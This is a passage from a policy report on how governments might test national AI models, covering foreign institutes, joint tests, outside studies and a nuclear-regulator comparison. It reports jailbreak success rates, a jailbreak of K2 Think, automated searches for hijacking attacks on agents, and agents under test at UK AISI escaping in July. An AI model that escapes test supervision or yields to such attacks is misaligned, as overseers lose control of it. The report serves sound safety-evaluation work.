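Tests of political bias are the hardest to defend as neutral measurement. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, but with 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Anthony Ozerov of Vals AI, a private evaluation company, put hundreds of political questions to Chinese, American and other models. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports that some Chinese models criticise their government freely,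 and that one answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. Ozerov's definition of a pro-China answer includes one that describes the government positively by Western liberal-democratic standards, so the result depends partly on whose standards the tester adopts. Qatar would have good reason to object if a foreign institute graded Fanar's answers on religion in this way, but much less reason to object to a hacking test.

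Others also use CAISI's findings in arguments that CAISI doesn't control. In June 2026 CNAS (2026) wrote in the present tense that DeepSeek-based agents are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions, although CAISI had measured this on a model from the year before. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, used NIST's finding that Z.ai's newest model was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The committees' first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. They also claimed that the model could write complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, relying on an unnamed American AI developer that competes with Z.ai.

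None of this makes the warnings wrong. CNAS argues that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do, not by how many months behind they are, and events in South Korea support this. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A Korean official who had read only that DeepSeek was eight months behind would have underestimated the risk.

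CAISI's evaluations are useful to governments that had no part in them. But CAISI picks the models that matter to the United States, and it has little reason to spend weeks on Switzerland's Apertus or Saudi Arabia's ALLaM. A small state that wants a thorough foreign test of its model will usually have to ask for one.

### The Network's joint tests

The United States, Britain, Singapore and Japan led the International Network's joint testing, which was meant more to find good methods than to judge particular models. In the first exercise, in 2024, members tested Llama 3.1, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. They concluded that testing across languages was possible but that they needed to agree on methods. Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, has summarised this exercise and the second.

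In the second exercise, the institutes tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. They used a general set of safety questions, a Japanese set of risky questions, and two cybersecurity benchmarks. This time the difficulty was in marking the replies, and automated marking did not solve it. An arithmetic problem has one right answer, but whether a reply to a risky question is safe is partly a matter of opinion, and translation changes both the question and the reply.

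Neither exercise included a national model, but they did cover the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, the three most common foreign bases for national models in the CNAS index. A government that builds on one of these could use the results as a starting point, though the members tested particular versions, and further training may have changed how the model behaves.

CAISI's work shows how easily two testers can get different scores for the same model. Its scores on a popular software engineering benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, tools and token limits. When it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and without that prompt the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent in CAISI's evaluation of 8 July and 24 percent in the joint assessment with Britain two weeks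 later.

The choice of task can reverse a conclusion about a model. In SaferAI's earlier tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks. CAISI found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten tasks in which it had to build an attack step by step. An institute that ran only the 30 requests might have concluded that GLM-5.2 was cautious.

The Network has tried to deal with this in its guidance. In a July document, it told evaluators to keep the model's settings and the marking criteria comparable, according to UK AISI. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members had agreed in February that evaluators should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, but not on how flexible a shared report template should be. Until they do, readers will learn little about which of two national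 models is safer by comparing a Japanese score with a Korean one, unless the two institutes planned the tests together.

The members scheduled a third exercise for April to July 2025 and considered three themes: harmful content across languages and cultures, cybersecurity, and agents. The Network had no settled chair at the time, which suggests the members were willing to do the work without one.

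### What an invitation would have to settle

There is no well-known case of a government asking a foreign institute to test its national model, though one may have done so privately. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 is a useful precedent for cooperation between institutes, but the model's developer, Moonshot AI, is a private company, and the Chinese government did not commission the test. Britain might be willing to test other countries' models, since Andy Burnham has offered them the expertise of Britain's institute.

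An agreement would matter most for a model that is not yet public, or one that a government never plans to publish, such as a Korean model trained on security data. The two states would first have to agree on access. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how limited access can weaken an assessment. The institutes published it four days before the weights were due, and because of how the model was hosted, they ran only some of their cyber tests. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wide. The test was still informative, because Kimi K3 never reached the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any program on the target, while the best American models did so in about 20 of the 41 tasks.

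To test a national model, visiting testers would want the weights, a version without the outer safeguards, and enough time. In August 2026 the White House discussed giving government testers up to 30 days with closed frontier models before release, which would be a reasonable starting point. If the developer fine-tuned a foreign model, the testers would also need the exact base version to see what the extra training changed.

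The host government would want to prevent copying of the model's weights, and the visiting institute would want to keep its test questions about weapons secret. If the visitors ran those questions on the host's computers, the developer could later train the model on them. The two institutes could instead run the tests on a separate machine in the host country that neither could copy from alone, and wipe it afterwards.

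The host ministry would presumably want to see the results first, but an institute that found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon could hardly hide this from its own government. CAISI's remit includes working with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on evaluations. An honest agreement would name the agencies in the tester's country that may see the findings, so that the host could decide whether it still wanted the test.

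The host and the visiting institute need to agree on a publication rule before anyone knows the results. If the host can suppress bad reports, the public can't rely on a good one, because it can't tell how many bad ones the host has withheld. The visitors could publish a summary by a fixed date and let the host remove only details that would help an attacker. South Korea and Singapore chose a weaker arrangement for their joint test of agents, identifying the models only by letter.

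The agreement should also say what happens after a bad result. According to UK AISI, France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start from the decision a test will inform and ask which results would change it. For a national model, the host might agree to delay publication if the model completes a simulated network attack more than a set number of times in ten attempts, and to allow a second test after repairs. The visiting institute could not enforce this, but the ministry that pays for the model could, by making the last part of the grant conditional on it. The two states would also need to agree who supervises AI agents during the tests and who is responsible if one escapes, as agents under test at UK AISI did in July.

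### Dependence, espionage and rivalry

The main reasons to invite foreign testers are their skill and their independence from the developer. Britain already has simulated networks and engineers that a small state would need years to build up. Foreign testers also don't answer to the ministry that paid for the model. That is valuable in Saudi Arabia and Japan, where the obvious domestic testers have close ties to the developer.

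A foreign institute isn't necessarily neutral, however, because a country with its own AI industry may have a stake in the model doing badly. The United States would be an awkward judge of a Korean model that competes with American ones, since the department that runs CAISI also promotes American technology. Agreeing on the tests in advance would help, as CAISI did with its own benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and so would choosing an institute from a country without a rival product. For now, Britain fits that description better than the United States, though it may not if the government takes up the proposal for a British model.

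The intelligence objection is strongest for models that ministries and armies will use. CAISI has software that searches automatically for hijacking attacks tailored to each model. If CAISI ran it on an AI agent that handles a foreign ministry's email, the American government could gain a working method for taking over that agent. Keeping the records in the host country would reduce the risk, but the visiting testers would remember much of what they saw. The objection barely applies to a published open-weight model, because any intelligence service can download the model and run the same search.

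Dependence on a foreign institute is a more practical worry. Britain lost early access to American models for 17 days at the White House's request, and a state that relies on another country's testers could lose them just as quickly. It might also wait a long time for testing. The British institute would probably test a new OpenAI model before a 40-billion-parameter model from Spain, and the evidence about risk would justify that choice.

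Relying on a foreign institute to test a national model is different from relying on a foreign model. A country that rents an American model can lose the service overnight, but if a foreign institute tests the country's own model and then withdraws, the model still runs and the country still has the results. Some governments may feel that a foreign test defeats the purpose of a national model, and they would be right if the agreement gave the institute a veto over release. The agreement does not need to include a veto, because the host can commit itself to a threshold and keep the final decision.

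Reciprocal testing would ease some of the worries about rivalry and espionage, since each side would hold the other's secrets and have reason to be careful with them. Japan and South Korea are plausible partners because both have national models and their institutes already work together. But as recently as April, Japan could not test models without help, so South Korea would at first give more than it got. The arrangement doesn't work with Britain, which has plenty of testers but no comparable model to offer in return.

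A joint team looks more promising for most states. The host would supply the computers and language speakers and keep custody of the weights, while the foreign institute would bring its simulated networks and its experience of getting the best out of a model. The British and American institutes published their joint results on Kimi K3 a week after its release, so such a team can be quick when both sides already use the same tools. The host's staff would also learn to run the tests, so the host would depend less on the foreign institute each time. India could gain more than most, because it has good engineers but no tester with a published record, and it has several open models in languages that the British institute can't easily test. It could begin with a public model such as EKA-1, whose weights need no protection and for which a disappointing result would cause little more than embarrassment.

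## Independent testing of open-weight national models

Universities, non-profits and security companies, like foreign institutes, can test published weights without permission. In January 2026 Consensus Drift found only three national model projects that were clearly closed: Brazil's SoberanIA at its launch, a model for internal government use in Oman and a pilot in Vietnam. Outside testing could therefore help governments that have few testers. So far outsiders have published a good deal about whether national models refuse harmful requests, but almost nothing about how much those models could help an attacker.

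### Eight outside studies

At least eight evaluations by people other than the developers appeared between September 2025 and October 2026. Some cover companies' own products that serve the same purpose as a national model, such as LG's earlier EXAONE models.

Researchers at Seoul National University made the widest comparison between countries, in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*. They sent each model 750 hostile prompts and counted how often it gave a harmful answer. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters gave one in 15.6 percent of attempts, compared with 32.2 to 73.6 percent for models from smaller companies with a mainly domestic market. Thailand's Typhoon and Sweden's Nordic-Llama, both further-trained versions of that Llama model, gave harmful answers two to three times as often as the original. But the 750 prompts came from ten underlying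 requests, and the researchers warn that other methods might change the ranking.

*SafeRBench* (2025) compares 19 reasoning models on ten measures of safety. EXAONE's combined score out of 100 was 35 for the version with 7.8 billion parameters and 40 for the version with 32 billion. In *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), a rival Korean developer reports that its attacks on EXAONE 3.5 with 7.8 billion parameters succeeded 49 percent of the time. The developer also found its own models more resistant to attack than others of similar size, a result that favours its own products.

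*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares two generations of Switzerland's 8-billion-parameter Apertus model. The share of hostile prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 6.8 to 0.3 percent in English and from 10.1 to 1.9 percent in translation. But the newer model refused 25 percent of the control requests that it should have answered, up from 10 percent. The study's degree of independence from the Apertus team is unclear.

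The fastest result came from Adversa AI, a security company that defeated the safeguards of the Emirati model K2 Think within hours of its release, according to SecurityWeek's *UAE’s K2 Think AI Jailbroken Through Its Own Transparency Features*. A single success shows that the safeguards can fail but not how often, so it can't be used to compare K2 Think's failure rate with those of other models.

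The other three studies test models in Arabic. In *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026), trained people rated the answers to 801 prompts that other people had written to provoke unsafe replies. *SalamahBench* (2026) uses a much larger set of prompts in standard Arabic and five regional dialects, and three AI models rate the answers. *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) uses 500 harmful prompts in dialect, with one AI model as the rater.

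| Study | Answers per model | Marker | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abed and colleagues | 801 | People | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 32%, ALLaM 42%, GPT-4o 46% |
| *SalamahBench* | About 50,000 | Majority of three AI models | ALLaM 2 1.3%, Fanar 2 2.2%, Karnak 1 6.8% |
| *ArabicDialectSafety* | 500 | One AI model | Fanar 2 1.0%, GPT-4o-mini 4.6% |

The percentages for *SalamahBench* are estimates from its published counts. Arabic models look alarmingly unsafe in the first row of the table and largely safe in the other two. Part of the difference comes from the prompts and the versions of the models, but the marking matters too. In *SalamahBench*, one AI marker rated 4,531 of Karnak's answers unsafe, while another rated only 380 unsafe. When Abed and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a marker, it flagged about 22 percent of the answers that people had rated unsafe. The very low figures in the table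 may therefore be too low.

The evidence that ALLaM performs well among Arabic models is firmer, since it scored well with human markers and with two of the three AI markers. That study isn't entirely independent either, because one of Abed's co-authors, M Saiful Bari, is also the lead author of the paper that introduced ALLaM.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

None of the eight studies measured a dangerous capability. About 46 of the 801 Arabic prompts concern guns, explosives and other illegal weapons, and the models did especially badly on them, but the raters judged how unsafe each answer was, not how much it would help someone cause harm.

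The one published case that comes close to independent testing of an open-weight national model took place before release. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the October version of the Swiss model, describes how three outside bodies were given early access. The Spiez Laboratory examined the model's knowledge of weapons of mass destruction. The Cyber-Defence Campus, a research centre of the Swiss defence ministry, assessed the overall risk, and the security company Orange Cyberdefense looked at hacking. Switzerland is not a member of the Network, but it is the only country in this comparison known to have had its weapons scientists examine a national model before its public release.

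The evidence from these tests is thin. The testers worked by hand, and the developers' account covers nine subjects, including weapons, health advice and defamation, in about three pages. That is too little detail for an outsider to judge how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full capabilities. The example still counts against the idea that open weights alone will lead to such tests, because these tests depended on an invitation and on government scientists.

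### What public weights make possible

Outside testers who have a model's weights can repeat a test exactly, because nobody else can change or withdraw the copy on their own machines. A company, by contrast, can change or withdraw an online service at any time. *TukaBench* (2026), a safety test in African languages, reports only the Grok 3 and Grok 4 results obtained before xAI retired both models during the study.

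Repeating tests is also a check on developers who evaluate their own models. *Jais 2* (2026) tested its Arabic model on about 5,800 prompts and rewrote one of the questions used to mark the responses, so that both refusals and unbiased answers to contested questions count as safe. The change may well be right, but because the Jais 2 models are open, anyone who doubts it can rerun the prompts and mark the responses with the original question.

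Testers with the weights can also record a model's internal signals as it answers and sometimes find knowledge that is missing from its reply. Unlike most developers, Xu and colleagues published a copy of Apertus 1.5 from each main stage of training, so testers can work out which stage strengthened or weakened a safeguard.

Finally, outsiders can train the model further and test it again, as an attacker might. AISI did this kind of work in October 2026 on open-weight protein models, whose developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data as a safeguard. The filtering worked and barely harmed the models' other abilities, but further training could undo it. Anyone testing such a model only through a website would have missed that. The Korean researchers' comparison of Typhoon with Llama also required access to both the base and the finished model.

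### What they cannot give

Outside tests of national models come late. In August 2026, Abed and colleagues published results for a version of Fanar that Qatar had replaced in March. Such results can still help an official decide whether to use a model, but they come too late to prevent its release.

Outsiders also lack the most sensitive test material, such as the British institute's private questions and the American government's new classified hacking tests. A university could write its own questions about viruses, but in India or the Emirates it would have no obvious government tester to tell about an alarming answer. Developers do not have to fix what outsiders find unless a law such as the EU's AI Act already requires them to reduce the risk.

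Neither outsiders nor regulators can recall a released model. Even the companies that signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter defending open models, accept that modified versions are hard to trace. As a partial remedy, the Apertus team requires people to accept its terms of use before downloading Apertus 1.5, which gives the developers a way to send them updates. But the licence lets users share copies, so the updates won't reach everyone, and an attacker would ignore them.

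### The American exemption for open models

Testing before release matters most for open models, yet the United States began by leaving them out. The voluntary framework that the White House showed AI companies on 4 August 2026 provides for up to 30 days of government testing but covers only closed models, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

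The administration wants American open models to spread. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said he hoped to make them the world's preferred choice and that any regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Open models are also cheaper and let users keep sensitive data private. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026) reports that these models did not yet match the best closed American ones, and that officials were trying to manage the risks without losing the technology race to China.

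A voluntary scheme would also have done little about Chinese developers. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the Washington firm Monument Advocacy said it was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen.

Critics replied that the exemption leaves out the models that worry Washington most. Some developers of open models feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have a government seal of approval (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that the exemption could give Chinese open models a boost. The safety objection is the strongest, because the framework covered only the models that a company can still withdraw after a bad result.

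The exemption may not last. Officials at the same meeting said they were considering adding open models, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that the White House was preparing to include open models that reach the frontier. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check which models it covered.

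This framework does not cover national models outside the United States, but the exemption could affect the many that start from Llama or Gemma. If the next American open model is released without government testing, CAISI could still test it afterwards, as it does with Chinese models, but by then some ministries might already have begun training their own models from it.

### Who pays, and which models get attention

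Nobody has a standing duty to pay for outside tests of national models. The eight studies came from universities, a rival developer and companies such as AI Astrolabe, which ran the human-rated Arabic test, and each group chose its own subject. AISI has offered outside researchers grants of up to £200,000 and announced 20 awards in April 2025, but those were for general AI safety research. India's grant for Anvil is the closest known case of a government paying outsiders to examine national models, although it pays for a tool rather than for tests.

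Researchers who are free to choose which models they test tend to pick well-known ones. The 2026 African-language test covers thirteen models from major developers, chosen because they are widely used. None is a national model. The test includes Alibaba's Qwen but not the Ugandan model that Consensus Drift lists as built on Qwen. AISI chooses open models for much the same reason.

Together, the eight studies cover about ten families of national or similar models. Arabic and Korean models are covered best, probably because both languages have active researchers. None of the studies includes Falcon, Spain's ALIA, Greece's Krikri or any Indian model. Most of the models tested have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and a likely reason is that larger models need more hardware. At one byte per parameter, A.X K1's 519 billion parameters take up at least 519 gigabytes, so a tester would need four Nvidia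 H200 chips just to hold the model. The 7-billion-parameter ALLaM fits on one graphics card.

The largest national models therefore depend mostly on their developers for safety results. In the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), SK Telecom reports that 12 percent of 224 hostile Korean prompts succeeded against A.X K2 when it answered without reasoning first, compared with 59 percent for A.X K1. Anyone can still download A.X K1, and SK Telecom published its result only once it had a better one to offer. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares Solar blind with a DeepSeek model on 835 turns of Korean conversation, and safety was among the areas where Solar led by the most. That test measures whether an answer suits Korean norms, which is useful in general but of little use to a security official.

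The Emirates' newest models have the same gap. *K2-Horizon* (2026), published in November by MBZUAI's team, describes a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters. The developers scored more than 16,000 answers from each model and ran 311 further tasks with AI agents, far more safety testing than most public developers do. But the questions behind the 16,000 answers were all in English. Outsiders with Arabic test sets could fill that gap quickly if they have the hardware.

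### When outsiders are enough

Outside testing can replace a state's own testing of refusals, bias and language. Universities have native speakers and publish their methods, and conflicting results from two groups are more informative than one government score. A ministry would only need to pay for the computing and make sure people mark a good sample of the answers. In South Korea, the state institute has not started testing any earlier than outside groups could, since it too has tested models only after release, as *Can't verify safety before launch?* found.

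Outsiders could also run the screening test for small models. If two independent groups reach the same result, a government has little reason to repeat the work. However, somebody has to commission these tests, since few researchers would choose to spend months confirming that an obscure model is harmless.

For a model that is near the frontier or has special training in security or biology, outside testing can supplement the state's own testing but not replace it, because the state needs results before the weights are public. Switzerland's arrangement is a good example to follow, because government scientists and a private company had access to the model first and everyone else could test it afterwards. Outsiders cannot independently test closed models such as Oman's, so the government has to test them itself or invite someone else to do it.

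## Nuclear newcomers: a regulator before a reactor

A country can buy its first nuclear reactor much faster than it can train people to judge whether the reactor is safe, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments to set up an independent regulator before they sign a contract for a reactor. Most governments that pay for AI models have done so before setting up a body to test them. The United Arab Emirates created a nuclear regulator before it chose a reactor, but it has released AI models without any known government tester.

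### The Milestones approach

The advice appears in the IAEA's *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* (2024), a guide that the agency first published in 2007 and has revised twice. The guide divides a country's preparations into three phases. In the first, the government works out what nuclear power would commit it to and decides whether to go ahead. In the second, it passes laws, studies sites and creates the main organisations. The third begins with the contract and ends when the first plant is ready to run. Each phase ends at a milestone, where the government can check its progress before moving on. The IAEA expects the three phases to take at least 10 to 15 years.

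At each milestone the country reviews its progress on nineteen issues, including law, finance, staff, the electricity grid, emergency planning, radioactive waste and the regulator. The government plans the regulator in the first phase and sets it up early in the second, so that by the time of the contract it has staff who can license a site, assess a design and oversee construction. Rules that could affect the choice of reactor should be ready before bidding. In the third phase the regulator licenses construction, inspects the work and decides whether the plant may operate.

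The IAEA wants the law to separate the regulator from everyone who promotes nuclear power, including other parts of the government. But it lets a new regulator use consultants, work with the supplier country's regulator and even adopt that country's rules, provided its own staff understand them. The IAEA admits that regulators in some countries have lagged behind the rest of the programme. It adds that small modular reactors, which are quicker to build, will make it harder for regulators to keep up.

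Countries can also ask the agency to send a review mission. One kind goes through all nineteen issues, and another examines the regulator alone.

### What binds and what is advice

The IAEA describes the guide as expert opinion and not a consensus of its member states, so a country that signed a contract before it had a regulator would not break any rule in it, and the missions are also voluntary.

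The binding duties come from treaties. Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety must have a regulator with enough authority, staff and money, keep it separate from bodies that promote nuclear power, and prohibit anyone from running a nuclear plant without a licence. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must account to the IAEA for all their nuclear material and admit its inspectors. A further agreement that gives inspectors wider access is optional.

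Members of these treaties must therefore have a regulator and a licence before they run a reactor, but they are only advised to create the regulator before signing the contract. That advice carries some weight because lenders look for a competent, independent regulator before they finance a plant.

### The Emirati regulator

The Emirati government published its nuclear policy in April 2008. A law of 23 September 2009 created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR). On 27 December that year, the state's new nuclear company, ENEC, chose a group led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation to build four reactors at Barakah, on the coast west of Abu Dhabi. These dates come from the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011).

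The Emirates thus followed the IAEA's sequence but left less time between steps than the agency recommends. FANR was three months old when ENEC chose the supplier and design, so it could hardly have assessed the design beforehand. It issued its first licence, for selecting a site, two months later. The arrangement worked because FANR had two and a half more years before it had to decide on full construction and ten before it had to decide on operation.

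FANR spent that time hiring. Its first director general, William Travers, had been a senior official at the American nuclear regulator and the IAEA. Its board, which takes licensing decisions, was entirely Emirati. By July 2012 it had 159 staff from 25 countries, 54 percent of them Emirati, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Young Emirati recruits trained under experienced foreigners. An IAEA review team of 13 senior regulators from 12 countries spent ten days there in December 2011. They thought the number of staff adequate but called the high proportion of expatriates a "vulnerability", and suggested that FANR set targets for training Emiratis. In June 2026 the president appointed Hamad Al Kaabi, who had represented the Emirates at the IAEA since 2008, to run the regulator (Aletihad, *UAE President issues Federal Decree appointing Director-General*, 2026).

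FANR also used a review that South Korea had already done. The Barakah design closely follows two Korean reactors, Shin Kori 3 and 4, which the Korean authorities had licensed for construction in 2008. FANR's deputy head, Christer Viktorsson, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the regulator could not delegate its responsibility to the Koreans but could use their work to concentrate on what mattered most.

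FANR sorted the sections of ENEC's safety report into two groups. A section needed a full review if it covered new technology or a major contributor to the plant's overall risk, if engineers had learned something relevant since the Korean approval, or if the design or conditions differed in the Emirates, where the sea is warmer and sandstorms are common. For the rest, FANR could rely on the Korean review if Korean rules met Emirati ones and the Koreans had explained their reasoning clearly. About 60 percent of the sections were in this second group.

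Even with that help, the review took 18 months and more than 150 person-years, and FANR sent ENEC almost 2,000 questions. Seven outside organisations from five countries did part of the work. The Fukushima accident happened three months after ENEC applied, and FANR made the company assess its lessons. This led to design changes that FANR would have missed if it had copied the Korean permit of 2008.

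FANR licensed construction of the first two reactors on 17 July 2012 and of the other two in September 2014. Operating them required a separate licence. Builders finished the first reactor in March 2018 (World Nuclear News' *UAE regulator in final leg of Barakah operating licence assessment*), but it stood idle until FANR licensed it in February 2020. It began supplying the grid that August, almost eleven years after the law that created FANR (Engineering News' *Barakah nuclear power plant*). The second reactor got its operating licence in March 2021 (Asia Business Daily's *UAE Approves Operation License for Barakah Nuclear Power Plant Unit 2*) and the third in June 2022.

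The two idle years show that a licence can hold back a finished plant in a project worth about $20 billion, but they do not prove that FANR was strict. The project announced a delay in 2017 to allow more time for international assessments and for the plant's staff to become proficient, according to NucNet's *UAE regulator conducting rigorous and stringent reviews* (2020). ENEC also had lessons to learn from Shin Kori 3.

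### Turkey's late regulator

Turkey agreed in 2010 that Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, would build, own and operate four reactors at Akkuyu on the Mediterranean coast. It already had a nuclear regulator, the Turkish Atomic Energy Authority, which also ran facilities that needed regulating (Nuclear Business Platform, *IAEA Endorses Türkiye Nuclear Regulatory Practices*). The authority licensed construction of the first reactor on 2 April 2018 (Çelik, 2018, *Turkey grants construction license to Akkuyu NPP*). On 9 July 2018, a decree replaced it with a separate Nuclear Regulatory Authority (NDK).

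| Step | Emirates (Barakah) | Turkey (Akkuyu) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of supplier | December 2009 | 2010 |
| Separate regulator | September 2009 | July 2018 |
| First construction licence | July 2012 | April 2018 |
| Original date for first reactor | 2017 | End of 2023 |
| First power | August 2020 | Rosatom hopes for early 2027 |

NDK is formally independent, with its own legal personality and finances, according to Mondaq's *Turkish Nuclear Regulatory Authority*. But the president appoints all five members of its board, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Turkish president to control new nuclear regulator* reports. The Emirati cabinet also appointed FANR's board, so the two regulators differ more clearly in the ministry above them. FANR reported to the Ministry of Presidential Affairs, which does not run energy policy, whereas a Turkish decree links NDK to the energy ministry (OECD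 Nuclear Energy Agency, *Unofficial Translation of the Turkish Presidential Decree No. 95*, 2025). Turkey's energy minister is negotiating with Canada and South Korea for more reactors.

NDK has also borrowed from Russia, its supplier's country. Anıl Belme, one of NDK's department heads, said that when people told NDK how the Russian regulator did something, it adopted the method if Turkish law allowed, though in some matters the Akkuyu company had to change its own approach. He spoke at an event organised by Rosatom, and Prime, a Russian state news agency, published his remarks in November 2026.

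Fuel has been at Akkuyu since April 2023, and NDK allowed commissioning work on the first reactor that December. In mid-November 2026 engineers were still testing the reactor with dummy fuel. Rosatom's head hoped to load real fuel in December and supply electricity in January or February, according to World Nuclear News' *Akkuyu 1 fuel loading 'could start next month'* (2026). That would be about three years late. Barakah's first reactor was also about three years late, so setting up the regulator late did not obviously cause Akkuyu's delay.

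The two cases therefore give little evidence on whether the order makes a plant safer or quicker to build. They give more evidence on what a late regulator can still influence. NDK began work after Turkey had settled the site, the supplier and the first construction licence. It could still refuse to let the plant run, but by then a refusal would have been much more expensive.

### What carries over to AI

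FANR's approach to hiring would carry over fairly well to AI testing. It built a working regulator from nothing in under three years by paying foreign specialists and leaving the decisions to its own citizens. A small country's AI testing team could be much smaller than FANR, but recruiting would be harder. FANR could hire experienced staff because other countries had regulated nuclear power for decades, while governments have been testing advanced AI only since 2023.

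FANR's use of the Korean review is the most useful precedent. For a fine-tuned national model, the base model is the equivalent of the Korean reactors. Fanar, for example, is built on Gemma, so a tester in Qatar could accept a foreign institute's evaluation of Gemma and concentrate on Fanar's extra training, how well its safeguards work in Arabic, and any new methods of attack since the evaluation. But South Korea handed over its whole safety report, whereas the British AI institute publishes most of its findings only in aggregate. FANR's own criteria would have ruled out relying on another body's review without the detail, so a tester would need an agreement with the foreign institute to see it.

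International review missions could also work for AI, although the International Network has no equivalent yet. The IAEA's team in Abu Dhabi examined the regulator before the reactor existed. A team from the Network could examine a new AI institute in the same way, looking at its staff, its independence and what it would do with an alarming result. The visitors would not need to see the model's weights or any questions about weapons, so they would avoid the hardest part of letting foreigners test the model itself. However, they would lack agreed standards like those the IAEA's reviewers used to assess FANR. The Network has agreed on some testing methods but not yet on how to interpret the results.

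### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference is that no country in this comparison requires a developer to get a government licence before releasing a model, so an AI institute with FANR's skills would still lack FANR's power to refuse one. Checks before release matter even more for AI, because a nuclear regulator can shut down a plant that turns out to be unsafe, but nobody can recall published weights.

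Time is nearly as important. FANR, the Emirati nuclear regulator, could start three months before the contract because the reactor took another decade. SK Telecom's group trained A.X K1 in about 73 days, so an AI institute that opened three months before the grant would probably still be recruiting when the model came out. The IAEA worries that reactors that are quicker to build will outpace regulators, and AI models take even less time. An AI tester would therefore have to be ready before the grant, a stricter requirement than the Emirates met.

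Nuclear fuel is scarce, and countries have to account for it. The IAEA's guide calls for safeguards at the plant and emergency arrangements at the regulator before any fuel arrives. Model weights cost almost nothing to copy, and Meta lets researchers download Llama without checking whether their government has a testing institute. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to fuel, because few companies make them and the United States controls their export. The United States could allow chip sales only to countries with a testing institute, but this would mainly affect large training runs, not small ones like Fanar's.

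A reactor also stays in one place, so FANR's inspectors could go to Barakah. ENEC counts more than 310 FANR inspections there, in South Korea and in the United States. Once a model is public, anyone can run it anywhere, but before release a national model usually sits on a few known machines, often in a public supercomputing centre. In that short period a government can inspect it much as it would a reactor, and it is in an even better position than FANR was if it also funds the model.

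The marginal-risk argument made about AI models does not apply to reactors, because a badly built reactor endangers the people around it even if better ones exist elsewhere. Regulating every national model like a reactor would waste testers' time on small language projects. The Emirati nuclear law partly addresses this problem by requiring FANR to match its control to the size of the hazard. For AI, that would mean keeping the full review for models near the frontier.

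### Proposals for AI

Most proposals to model AI oversight on the IAEA have focused on its inspections. In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like the IAEA, with authority to inspect them. Such a body would put an international check on the strongest developers, but it would not guide a country building its first model on what to set up beforehand.

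*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the nuclear sequence by proposing an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, for meeting standards of oversight. Other countries could then refuse to sell specialised chips to uncertified countries. The scheme would provide an outside judgement of the regulator and a supplier who insists on it, both of which AI now lacks. But it would need the agreement of the countries that make the chips, and it would not cover a government that fine-tunes a downloaded model on chips it already owns.

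Neither proposal deals specifically with governments that fund their own models. Those governments can make testing a condition of the grant without needing a treaty. A ministry that did so would have some of a nuclear regulator's licensing power, though only over models it funds. It would also be judging its own project, a conflict of interest that the IAEA's rule on independence is meant to prevent, so the testers would need to answer to someone outside the ministry.
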